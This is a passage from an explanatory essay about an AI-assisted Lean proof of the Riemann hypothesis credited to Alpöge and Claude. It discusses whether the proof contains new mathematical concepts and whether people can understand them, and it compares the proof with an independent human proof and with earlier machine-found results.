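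Alpöge does not fully understand the proof either. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Alpöge warned that his summary of them "might make zero sense". According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks Alpöge played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore. So if the proof contains a new concept, people will have to work out whether it came from Claude, Alpöge or both.

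Before the proof appeared, the mathematician Terence Tao said that solving the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas of it. A new type of mathematics would probably bring new concepts, but a new connection might need only old ones. There may also be more than one way to prove the hypothesis. On the day Alpöge published, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, released an unfinished proof that he had written over almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford, his former thesis adviser, considers it credible and says its approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's. If Masullo's proof can be completed, people could have proved the hypothesis without whatever concepts Claude used.

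Mathematicians' expectations have also had to change quickly. In February 2026, Fields Medalist Martin Hairer said he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept" (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). He said this before the October and November proofs existed, so his remark is not evidence about what they contain.

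A Lean proof can't contain a concept that is impossible to define in existing terms, because every definition in it depends on earlier definitions and ultimately on a small set of basic rules that people wrote. By the three grades, any new concept in the proof is therefore, formally, at most an unnamed one. But a definition that runs to thousands of lines may be as hard to think with as a grue-like category with ten thousand clauses. A mathematician could check every line and still not see why the result had to be true. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand.

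The proof also records only the steps that worked, not why Claude tried them. If Claude used some concept to choose promising steps, that concept might not appear anywhere in the 17 million lines. Mathematicians would then have the same difficulty that Go players had with move 37, and would have to look for the concept in Claude's activations or in its approach to other problems.

People have already learned a method from one machine's proof. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture about distances between points. A week later, human researchers adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The technique may not have involved a new concept, but using it on a different problem took more understanding than checking the original proof. Mathematicians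 may be able to learn from the Riemann proof in the same way once it is readable. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has cut it to about 76,000 lines.
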